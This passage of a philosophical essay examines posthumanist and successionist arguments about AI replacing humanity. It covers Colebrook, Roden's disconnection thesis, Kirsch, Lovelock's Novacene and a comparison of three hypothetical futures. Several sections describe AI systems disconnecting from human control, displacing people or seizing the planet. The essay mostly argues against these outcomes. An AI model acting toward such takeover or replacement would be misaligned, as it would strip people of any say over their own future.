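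Benatar's argument supports ending humanity, but not creating an AI successor. If an AI can suffer, its makers harm it by creating it, as parents harm a child. Faggella's promise of bliss that humans can't imagine would make no difference, because a mind that doesn't exist isn't missing any. If the AI can't suffer, Benatar has no objection to creating it, but no reason to want it either. Most people reject the argument because they think a good life with some pain in it is worth starting. Anyone who rejects it for that reason can't also use it to argue that humanity should end.

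### Colebrook's question about the value of life

Colebrook thinks other posthumanists have stopped too early. In *Death of the PostHuman* (2014) she asks why people want the human species to survive at all. The Czech philosopher Michael Hauser sets out her reasoning in *Od posthumanismu k hyperhumanismu* ("From posthumanism to hyperhumanism", 2024).

Posthumanists deny that human life is worth more than other life, but they still assume that life itself is valuable. Braidotti, for example, builds her ethics on *zoe*, the vital force that she thinks runs through all living things. Colebrook argues that the standard for valuing life comes from the human self-image. As she sees it, people admire living things for sustaining themselves, giving themselves a form and choosing between options. They give animals that make more choices a stronger claim to live, and they don't count what is formless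 or inert as life at all. On her view, a consistent posthumanist should therefore stop treating the value of life, including human life, as beyond question.

A theodicy is an attempt to justify God despite the evil in the world. Colebrook thinks people now need an "anthropodicy", which would justify the continued existence of humans despite what they have done to the planet.

According to Hauser, she doesn't mean that people should try to bring about their own end. She believes civilisation will end anyway, through mass extinction, exhausted resources and climate change, and she wants people to face this. She allows that some humans may survive in small societies without civilisation as we know it. She therefore mostly thinks through human disappearance rather than welcoming it, though she also rejects one of the usual reasons for preventing it.

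Colebrook also distrusts Foucault's image of man vanishing like a face drawn in sand. She thinks it comforts people, but dead reefs, melted glaciers and thousands of lost species show how deep a mark man has left. *Posthumous Life*, a volume she edited with Jami Weinstein, requires its contributors to imagine a world after the demise of humanity, rather than one in which enhanced humans carry on, as Rosenthal (2023) explains in *Anthropocene Afterlives*.

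Her question also applies to an AI successor, which would have to justify its existence if humans do. Successionists value such an AI because it would preserve itself, organise matter and make choices better than people can, but she calls that standard a bias.

However, her argument shows less than it seems to. People may have got their idea of value from looking at themselves, but that origin doesn't show that human life is worthless. And people don't ordinarily have to prove their worth to be allowed to live. If a hospital asked a patient to show that the planet was better off with her in it, she could rightly answer that she wants to live and that the hospital has no business asking.

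### Hauser's objections

Hauser thinks Colebrook follows posthumanism to its logical conclusion, and that this conclusion should put people off. He argues that accepting human extinction is also bad for other species, which will go on dying out unless people change the economic system that is killing them. People work for that change largely because they want to avoid their own extinction. If they accept extinction, they lose this motive, do nothing, and in effect consent to the loss of other species. Hauser considers this worse than ordinary anthropocentrism, because a person who protects bees only because she needs them to pollinate her food still protects them.

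The weak step in Hauser's argument is the claim about motives. People can want to save other species for those species' own sake, and MacCormack accepts human extinction while still campaigning for animals. But Hauser's claim doesn't need to be true of everybody. If most voters care more about their grandchildren than about other species, persuading them that there will be no grandchildren would probably reduce support for protecting those species considerably.

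Hauser makes a stronger point about responsibility. Only humans can wreck the whole planet's living systems or decide to repair them. Hauser thinks a duty that belongs to humans alone makes them exceptional, so a consistent posthumanist would have to reject it. That goes too far, since a special duty doesn't imply a higher rank. But the duty itself is a problem for MacCormack. Conservationists have removed rats from hundreds of islands where ships had brought them, and seabirds have returned to nest there. If people died out, nobody would finish that work or look after the nuclear waste.

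Hauser accuses Braidotti of replacing the old myth of Man with a new myth of nature as a flow of positive energy. He points out that *The Posthuman* shows a cat in place of Leonardo's Vitruvian Man but leaves out the mouse that the cat has torn apart, and he asks how a lynx and a hare are equal. This is funny but not quite fair, because Braidotti's egalitarianism concerns how people should treat animals, not how lynxes treat hares. Hauser is more persuasive when he asks who would carry out her politics. A movement needs long-term strategy, discipline and the ability to tell allies from opponents, and he doubts that a "nomadic" subject who dissolves into networks could manage any of these.

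His alternative, hyperhumanism, starts by having people imagine the extinction of all life as vividly as they can. He expects that they will then want to resist extinction, and will turn to the highest achievements of human thought, art and politics for help. He admits the idea still lacks a clear definition. It would also need to avoid reviving the admiration for a few great men that posthumanists spent decades criticising.

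### Roden's disconnection thesis

Roden is the only one of the three philosophers whose theory has an obvious place for AI. He calls it speculative posthumanism, and its central claim is that descendants of present-day humans could cease to be human because of technical changes. Transhumanists think enhancing people would be good, but Roden claims only that posthumans could exist and leaves open whether they would be better than us.

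David Roden's *The Disconnection Thesis* (2013), whose argument he develops in *Posthuman Life* (2014), defines the posthuman without saying what a human essence is. It describes a system, the "Wide Human", made up of people and everything that both depends on them and contributes to their way of life, including cities, languages, farm animals and toothbrushes. A "wide descendant" is anything that a part of this system produces by technical means, or anything that such a product produces in turn. It may be an altered person, an uploaded mind or an AI. A wide descendant becomes posthuman when a technical change lets it function and reproduce outside the system, and its own wide descendants are then posthuman too.

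Roden (2018), in *Disconnection at the Limit*, calls such beings "feral technological entities". He adds that they must be agents, which means at least that they can maintain themselves. Otherwise every shipwreck and discarded phone would count as posthuman, because people no longer use them.

Suppose two equally clever AIs run two data centres. One relies on human technicians and a human power company. The other has acquired its own mines, generators and repair robots, and sets its own goals. Only the second is posthuman in Roden's sense. In 2013 he wrote that current AI did not qualify because people had to build, maintain and power it. In late 2026, AI's supply chain still depends on people. Roden's definition is useful because it shows when the argument from entanglement would stop working.

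Disconnection doesn't require humans to disappear, just as a pig can go feral without the farmer dying. Some disconnections might be wonderful, but Roden accepts that others could quickly kill everyone or do something even worse. He mentions Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando*, in which trading software takes over the economy and grinds up inhabited planets for more productive use.

This uncertainty leads to what he calls the posthuman impasse. People have a duty to assess what their technology may produce, but posthumans could be so different that no one can assess them in advance. Some might have experiences without being anyone in particular, so their lives could not go well or badly.

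Roden tries to resolve the impasse by arguing that disconnection is "diachronically emergent", meaning that its important features emerge over time and nobody can work them out from the starting point. People could therefore judge posthumans only after some had appeared. He concludes that if we have an interest in judging posthumans, we have an interest in making or becoming them.

Roden considers the objection that a precautionary principle would rule out disconnection. Under this principle, people who want to do something dangerous must first show that it won't go badly wrong, and nobody could show this about disconnection. Roden replies that a very strict version would forbid almost everything, including giving up a technology, since that has unknown effects too. A milder version requires some evidence of harm before anyone acts to prevent it, but that evidence would appear only when the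 technology was nearly ready. In the nineteenth century, for example, the logicians Boole and Frege helped lay the foundations of programming languages, but no one then could have forecast what computers would do. He argues that even cautious people therefore have to develop the technology far enough to assess its danger.

The reply supports getting close to disconnection, but not going through with it. A chemist who wants to know whether a new compound is poisonous has a reason to test it, but not to put it in the town's water. If disconnection went badly, there might be nobody left to use what was learned. Roden says that disconnection could happen gradually, the way new species form, and might remain partial. In that case people could study the early stages and stop, as a sensible precautionary principle would recommend.

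In the later article he adds that becoming posthuman could change who has a say in the decision, so people can't deliberate about it without already starting to settle it. He infers that ordinary politics couldn't decide the matter. This conclusion gives successionists little support, because if nobody can authorise the change, nobody has the right to impose it on everyone else.

The successionist also needs to claim that the successors would be worth more than the people they replaced, and Roden's view rules out claiming this in advance. He says we can't assume that a world of posthumans without humans would be worse than a world of humans without posthumans. By the same reasoning, we can't assume that it would be better. An AI could satisfy his definition completely and still be worthless. We know much more about what the humans would lose. Roden thinks through the disappearance of humans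 and allows that it might not be a disaster, but he gives no reason to bring it about.

### Are these one revolt?

In *The Revolt Against Humanity* (2023), the critic Adam Kirsch argues that ecological antihumanism and transhumanism are two forms of the same revolt, and that their supporters have more in common than they realise. In his Atlantic article on the same thesis, *The People Cheering for Humanity's End*, he says that both groups look forward to a world from which humans have disappeared, "and rightfully so".

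Antihumanism rejects "the human" as the foundation of knowledge, history or value, and only some antihumanists welcome extinction. Kirsch describes a narrower "Anthropocene anti-humanism" that comes from disgust at what people have done to nature. In The American Scholar, he compares humanity to a climber on a crumbling ledge. Antihumanists expect the climber to fall and transhumanists expect the climber to ascend out of sight, but both expect *Homo sapiens* to disappear. He thinks both movements appeal to people who long for a great moral cause and are ready to make a sacrifice for it.

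Kirsch is right that both groups deny that humanity in its present form has any claim to last forever, and that their rhetoric can sound alike. But he uses "disappear" in too many senses. People whose great-grandchildren live to 300 and have better eyesight have not died out in the sense that MacCormack intends. Kirsch counts the philosopher Toby Ord as a transhumanist, but Ord wrote *The Precipice* (2020) to warn about extinction, which he puts at about a one-in-six risk over the next century.

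The thesis that these thinkers are in revolt against humanity fits MacCormack fairly well, since she thinks humans should go extinct. Colebrook questions whether anyone can justify human survival, which is not the same as calling for extinction. Roden isn't really in revolt, since he expresses neither disgust at humans nor confidence in their successors.

*Humanity Does Not Strike Back*, in The New Atlantis, reports that Kirsch finds the extinctionists' "logic of impermanence" hard to refute because humans will die out some day anyway. But eventual extinction is not a reason to accept extinction now, just as the fact that every patient will die some day is not a reason for doctors to stop treating them.

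The astronomer Milan Ćirković attacks the symmetry from the transhumanist side. In *The penalty of Adams* (2026) he argues that Kirsch misunderstands evolution, because new forms of life don't have to wipe out old ones. Bacteria flourished after more complex cells appeared, and birds flourished alongside mammals. He says most living transhumanists consider human extinction neither necessary nor desirable. He adds that extinction, unlike the transhumanist path, prevents any further choices.

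Ćirković's examples show that coexistence is possible, but he treats them as evidence that it is likely. He says that the arrival of organisms that use oxygen did not cause the extinction of those that don't. That is true of the group as a whole, but many organisms that don't use oxygen probably died as it built up, and the survivors live mostly in mud, guts and other places without it. Every other human species has died out since ours appeared. Ćirković dismisses the fear that AI will exterminate us as "unsupported nonsense", but the history of bacteria doesn't justify that much confidence.

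Ćirković also defines transhumanism so broadly that it covers anyone who thinks reason and knowledge can improve the human condition. Under that definition, it is unsurprising that few transhumanists want everyone dead. The successionists at Faggella's symposium are a much smaller group, and Kirsch's description fits some of them better than Ćirković admits.

His point about choices is stronger, and it counts against successionists as well as MacCormack. If humanity survives, people can still decide later to have fewer children or to build successors, but once humanity is gone, nobody can reverse the decision, even if the successors turn out to feel nothing.

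Ćirković reports Kirsch's warning that antihumanists and transhumanists might join forces against the humanists in the middle. Such an alliance could perhaps last for a while, but the two camps would disagree as soon as they had to decide what to do with the land. Kirsch says that antihumanists think the universe can have meaning without conscious minds, while transhumanists think it can't. For Faggella, a planet of forests and whales with no higher intelligence would mean that the flame had stopped spreading. MacCormack would see a planet of data centres as the human project continuing without humans.

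## A test case: gradual, voluntary replacement by many kinds of AI

In one possible future, people freely stop having children over two centuries, forests and fisheries recover, and many kinds of AI remain. This would give both MacCormack and Faggella part of what they want. Most posthumanist objections to replacement concern a change that somebody imposes, that puts a single kind of mind in charge, or that wrecks the living world. This future has none of those features, so it tests whether critical posthumanists object to replacement itself.

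Comparing it with two others makes it easier to judge. All three are stipulations, and nobody is forecasting them:

- In future A, a few companies impose one AI system on the world and humans die out.
- In future B, one billion humans live alongside many kinds of AI and a recovering biosphere.
- In future C, humans freely stop having children over 200 years and leave behind many kinds of AI and a recovering biosphere.

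Five commitments recur in the work of Braidotti, Haraway, Hayles and Herbrechter, although none of them has drawn up this list and they don't all stress the same ones. They refuse to rank species, and they think living things and technologies depend on one another. They want many kinds of being to flourish. They think people affected by a change should take part in deciding on it. They see life as embodied and as limited by what the planet can support.

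| Commitment | A: one imposed AI | B: a shared planet | C: no more children |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ranking of species | Fails, because the companies put their system above everyone | Passes if neither people nor AIs may sacrifice the other | Passes unless people stop because they think AIs deserve the planet more |
| Mutual dependence | Fails, because the system discards the people it relied on | Passes, for as long as the dependence lasts | Ends for humans, may continue between AIs and wildlife |
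| Diversity of kinds | Fails, because one system takes the place of many peoples | Passes | Divided: more wildlife and many AIs, but no humans |
| Participation of those affected | Fails | Passes if the population fell by choice | Doubtful, because the choice may not be free |
| Embodied life within ecological limits | Unclear | Passes if the AIs limit their growth | Passes at first, with no humans left to object if it stops |

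### Why a greener takeover still fails

A doesn't specify what happens to wildlife, so a successionist might try to make A more acceptable by adding some. If the companies' system replanted every rainforest, it would satisfy the ecological commitment, but it would still have displaced 8.3 billion people who had no say, along with all their ways of living.

A referendum wouldn't justify it either. If 60% of the world voted for the system, the other 40% would die out because of a decision they had opposed. That would violate Braidotti's right to refuse, because a majority can set everyone's tax rate but can't consent to other people's disappearance on their behalf.

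### How B reaches one billion people

B would fail the test of participation if famine or forced sterilisation had removed seven billion of the more than 8 billion people alive now, even though B looks easy to accept.

Haraway has argued for a voluntary decline in the human population that stops well short of extinction. In *Anthropocene, Capitalocene, Plantationocene, Chthulucene* (Haraway 2015), she hopes that within a couple of hundred years there might be two or three billion people again. Her slogan is "Make kin, not babies!" She concedes, according to ArtReview, that population control has usually served states better than it has served women, so her hope depends on who decides.

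C could look exactly like B for more than a century. Suppose that people live to 80, that generations are 30 years apart, and that women have one child each on average from now on. By a rough calculation, the population would fall to about one billion in 120 years, and more than 100 million people would still be alive after 200 years. Humans would disappear only if later generations stopped having children altogether. Anyone who prefers C has to explain what would be gained if the last billion people disappeared.

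B has a different weakness. Torres doubts that coexistence would last once posthumans ran the world, and humans could not rely on the AIs' promise to share the planet if the AIs had no reason to keep it.

### Lovelock's reason for machines to protect forests

The British scientist James Lovelock thought they would have one. In the 1970s he and Lynn Margulis developed the Gaia hypothesis, which holds that living things and their surroundings form a single system that keeps the Earth habitable. In *Novacene* (2019), he predicts that AI systems will soon design and build beings thousands and then millions of times more intelligent than people. He calls these beings cyborgs, although, unlike Haraway's, they contain no flesh.

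In *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (2020), an extract published in Nautilus, Lovelock says people needn't fear a war with cyborgs because both sides will need the organic world to keep the Earth cool. By his figures, the Sun has grown 20% brighter in 3.5 billion years. That should have heated the Earth's surface to about 50°C, and he credits life with preventing it. In a comparison reported by NZ Herald, he says a conifer stays cooler than a slate roof on a hot day because the tree evaporates water. Lovelock thinks silicon-based life couldn't regulate the planet on its own, so the machines would have to look after the trees.

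This is a much better basis for coexistence than goodwill, because it appeals to the machines' own interests. But it protects trees and plankton more than it protects people. *Our Cyborg Progeny*, a review in the London Review of Books, observes that humans don't seem necessary for controlling the climate and asks whether the cyborgs would keep us out of nostalgia. Lovelock expects them to see us roughly as we see plants. He imagines them exhibiting live humans, much as Kew Gardens exhibits plants to Londoners. He meant this kindly, but the people on exhibit would have no say in the arrangement.

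The machines may also have less reason to keep the planet cool than it seems. In *Gaia’s Fever*, Lovelock puts the limit for any kind of life on an ocean planet at 47°C, and says that even silicon-based intelligence could not cope beyond it. Computer chips often run hotter than that, but he worries that the oceans would fill the air with water vapour, which traps heat, until the Earth ended up like Venus. The present average is about 15°C, so a machine that wanted only to stay below the limit could let the planet warm by 20 degrees, which would kill a great many of the species alive today.

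Lovelock answers that the Earth could probably withstand a rise of 5 or even 10 degrees in quiet times, but not if an asteroid or a huge volcanic eruption then disabled its cooling system. A prudent machine would therefore keep the planet as cool as it could. This is a sensible argument for cooling, but it supports keeping forests only while they are the best way to cool the planet.

Lovelock doesn't expect them to remain so. *Cyborgs will replace humans and reshape the world, famed scientist says* (Powell, 2019) describes a later part of the book, in which the cyborgs might cover large areas with mirrors to reflect sunlight, then replace green plants with solar-powered ones and grow trees that bear batteries instead of fruit. Oxygen levels would plummet. "Eventually, organic Gaia will probably die," Lovelock writes, and he doubts that the cyborgs would grieve for us. Even in the passage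 about keeping the peace, he says the machines will need organic life "initially at least".

*Novacene* therefore begins as something like B and ends with neither people nor forests. Lovelock treats this as the next stage of evolution, not as anyone's decision. The London reviewer objects that such a story "leaves no room for justice", because it presents the harm that a small part of humanity has done to everyone else as a natural process. The same objection applies to the machines' decision to replace the forests. For B to last, the AIs would have to value other life for its own sake, or people would need enough power to hold them to an agreement.

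### Herbrechter's condition for technological life

Such an agreement could use the condition that Herbrechter sets for extending solidarity to technological life, which is that nobody places it above biodiversity.

The condition would limit what the AIs in B could do. Suppose a colony of AIs needs a river to cool its machines and a species of salmon needs the same river to spawn. Under Herbrechter's rule the AIs' interest would count, but their greater intelligence wouldn't entitle them to the river. They would have to build elsewhere or use less water. Lovelock's cyborgs would break the rule by replacing the trees.

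It is less clear that AIs would share the mortality on which Herbrechter bases solidarity. He says that every biological being lives in a body that will decay, and that having death in common should motivate people to extend solidarity to as many forms of life as possible. An AI with backups in several countries might not share this mortality. One possible remedy, which Lavazza and Vilaça mention for other reasons, is for designers to limit the lifespans of artificial successors, which would push those successors to build new ones. In their reply to a critic, *That’s Why is Worth Continuing to Think About Our Successors* (Lavazza and Vilaça 2024), they also consider hybrids that combine electronics with brain organoids, small pieces of brain-like tissue grown in a laboratory. Such hybrids would need food and warmth and could die.

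But if a machine can suffer or enjoy its life, it would be unkind to build it to die just so that it qualifies for solidarity. Needing things from a shared planet seems a better qualification than dying. An AI that can lose its power supply has a stake in how others treat the river, whether or not it will die of old age.

Herbrechter would probably still reject C. He considers two responses to the ecological crisis nihilistic. One is to use up the world as fast as possible and hope for a restart, and the other is to withdraw from it by rewilding the land and aiming for zero consumption. He objects that both give up on the world as it is, with its beauty and care as well as its suffering. C is the second response taken to its limit. He also wants technologies that leave the widest range of future decisions for protecting the biosphere, and a world without humans would lack the only beings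 so far known to make such decisions.

MacCormack would welcome the end of human births in C but object to the machines. So two people who share most of the five commitments can disagree about C for opposite reasons.

### Successors as an insurance policy

Lavazza and Vilaça have worked out in some detail what leaving AIs behind as our successors would involve. In their case, unlike in C, nobody wants humans to disappear. People build the successors only because the Earth is becoming uninhabitable.

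Lavazza and Vilaça take their model from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a mother wants a robot companion to study her seriously ill daughter closely enough to replace the girl. They imagine robots learning from particular people in this way. Nobody could build billions of these robots, so someone would have to decide whom to copy. Lavazza and Vilaça ask whether only the young should qualify and whether criminals should be excluded. They also consider favouring people with the richest inner lives, who might be writers or old people who have been through a great deal.

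Lavazza and Vilaça's proposal illustrates Braidotti's question about who gets selected and by what procedure. They doubt that the world's cultures could agree on an answer by voting, so they would let a machine-learning algorithm choose. They admit that its data and designers may be biased, and add that people could vote to rely on it. Because a wrong choice could not be corrected after extinction, they want the most capable judge, but that is at least as good a reason to let many people check the judge's work.

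They also see a danger in sameness. A population of kind, submissive Klaras might not cope, so the algorithm could produce a mix whose members complement one another. That would give some variety, but the diversity Braidotti wants comes from communities that choose different paths for their own reasons, and a single selection procedure can't supply it. Forty systems that one company trained on the same data, to serve the same customers, are probably closer to one kind than to forty, so the phrase "many kinds of AI" in B and C needs some checking.

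Lavazza and Vilaça report and answer three doubts raised by the philosopher Walter Glannon. He questioned whether successors without feelings could have value, and whether beings designed to make the right decisions would be superior to humans if they lacked the "freedom to fall". He also argued that nobody can choose the successors' traits from a neutral standpoint. Lavazza and Vilaça reply that the successors would have to adapt to a changed planet, which would give them some freedom, including the freedom to go wrong. They concede the point about neutrality and accept that the successors would rest on human ideas in every relevant respect. Even an algorithm would therefore produce successors with the traits its designers admired.

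They answer that unfeeling successors could still be useful, because they might restart life from chemicals or speed up the evolution of new conscious beings. Erler (2024), in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, is not persuaded that this would make them very valuable. He thinks few of us would want extra years of life if we had to spend them like sleepwalkers, unaware of anything, even if we became superb pianists. He also doubts that a world of unconscious AIs improving at science and chess would have much value. He thinks the case for building successors would be much stronger if they were conscious.

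C is less bleak than Erler's world because it still contains whales and crows, so plenty of feeling would remain even if its AIs turned out to feel nothing. But B also contains the whales and crows, along with a billion people who are certainly conscious.

Erler also objects that Lavazza and Vilaça are too quick to accept extinction, when the effort might be better spent on preventing it. They answer that people can do both, with the successors as insurance in case prevention fails. They also say explicitly that they don't want to hasten the end of humanity because humans are imperfect. This is a reasonable defence of their proposal, but it means that the proposal doesn't support C. The Earth in C is habitable and getting healthier, and having successors ready in case humanity dies out is no reason to bring about its end.

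### Whether people would really be choosing

C stipulates that people freely choose to stop having children. In practice, it might be very hard to tell whether the choice was free. South Korean women have had fewer than one child each on average since 2018, and nobody ordered them to. But in a survey of 14 countries that the United Nations Population Fund published in 2025, 39% of people said that money had limited, or would limit, the number of children they had.

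AI could add to this pressure. If it took over most paid work while rents stayed high, many couples who wanted two children would have none. Nobody would have coerced them, and the birth rate would be the same as if they had willingly made way for machines. A company that owned both the machines and the flats might describe the result as humanity's choice.

A government could run a fairly practical test by guaranteeing every couple a secure home, an income and childcare. If births rose, a lack of money had partly caused the earlier decline. If they stayed near zero for decades, the claim that people were choosing not to have children would be much more believable.

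Even then, almost everyone would have to agree, as in MacCormack's plan. People have never agreed unanimously about anything in family life. If every community on Earth gave up having children within 200 years, that would itself be a reason to suspect that something was pressuring them.

The later generations would also have less choice than the earlier ones. Imagine a woman of 25 in the year 170 of the decline, when only a few thousand people her age are left. She is free to have a child, but the child would have few playmates, might never meet a partner, and might be taught only by machines. The people who stopped having children a century earlier narrowed her options and couldn't ask her first.

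*What's wrong with human extinction?* (Finneron-Burns 2017) gives a reason to take this woman seriously. Finneron-Burns considers four things that might make extinction wrong: the loss of people who would have been born, the loss of rational life and civilisation, the pain or death of people already alive, and the psychological trauma they would suffer. On her contractualist view, only the last two count. C avoids violent death, but perhaps not the trauma. The philosopher Toby Handfield similarly thinks the strongest reasons to prolong the species come from the attachments and projects of its last few generations. He also expects impartial reasons to favour ending the species eventually, which partly supports C, but he predicts a difficult and possibly tragic conflict for those last generations.

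Some versions of C would be gentler. A reader commenting on the LessWrong post *There are two moral worldviews* could endorse humanity giving up most biological reproduction for other ways of creating new life, especially if individuals had become immortal. In that case, the woman of 25 would keep her friends. But humans would still exist in some form, so this would be closer to B, with families formed in unusual ways.

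### Losing a kind of being

Even if the choice is free and nobody suffers, a posthumanist can still object that C removes one kind of being from the world, and that anyone who values diversity should regret this as they would regret the loss of gorillas. This objection doesn't require ranking humans above gorillas.

In *On the survival of humanity*, the philosopher Johann Frick (2020) defends a related idea without appealing to posthumanism. He contrasts two reasons for keeping humanity going. One is to maximise the number of happy lives. The other is that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake, and sustaining it is the right response to that value. On the second view, just as a thousand new paintings would not make up for a burnt Vermeer, a trillion contented AIs would not make up for humanity's absence.

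*Why prevent human extinction?* (2024) argues against views of this type because they inevitably lead to conflicts between values. For example, if humanity could survive only because people had children they didn't want, humanity's final value would count in favour of making people have them. Most posthumanists would find that repellent, and the feminists among them would already be familiar with this kind of argument.

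A successionist could also use one of Frick's own examples against him. *'Humanity'* recounts his case of human generations that follow one another without knowing that earlier ones existed. The species survives, but much of what we mean by humanity is lost. If so, the successionist may say, AIs that remember Shakespeare and the invention of bread would preserve much of humanity without the species. They would preserve some of it, but they would know about bread from reading. Anyone who thinks of life as embodied will find a record of what eating was like a poor substitute for someone who feels hunger.

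Dying languages suggest a way to weigh diversity against freedom. Many have disappeared because parents thought their children would find work more easily if they spoke another language, and sometimes because schools punished children for using their own. People who value linguistic diversity think somebody should stop the punishments and pay for lessons, so that families who want to keep their language can, but they don't think anyone should force a child to speak her grandmother's language. If the last speakers still let it go, that is a loss, but the speakers haven't wronged anybody.

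In C, this would require a posthumanist society to make it easy to keep having children, even for the last few thousand people who might want to, and would forbid it to compel anyone. If humanity ended anyway, that would be a loss but not a crime. This answer separates posthumanists from humanists who think people have a duty to continue the species, and from successionists, who would celebrate the outcome.

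It doesn't give anyone a reason to prefer C. By the time the population had fallen to one billion, wildlife would already be recovering and many kinds of AI would already exist. A successionist can say that the last billion people use land and energy that better minds could use, but that argument requires ranking minds. MacCormack would still have to show that a billion people couldn't learn to live without dominating other animals.
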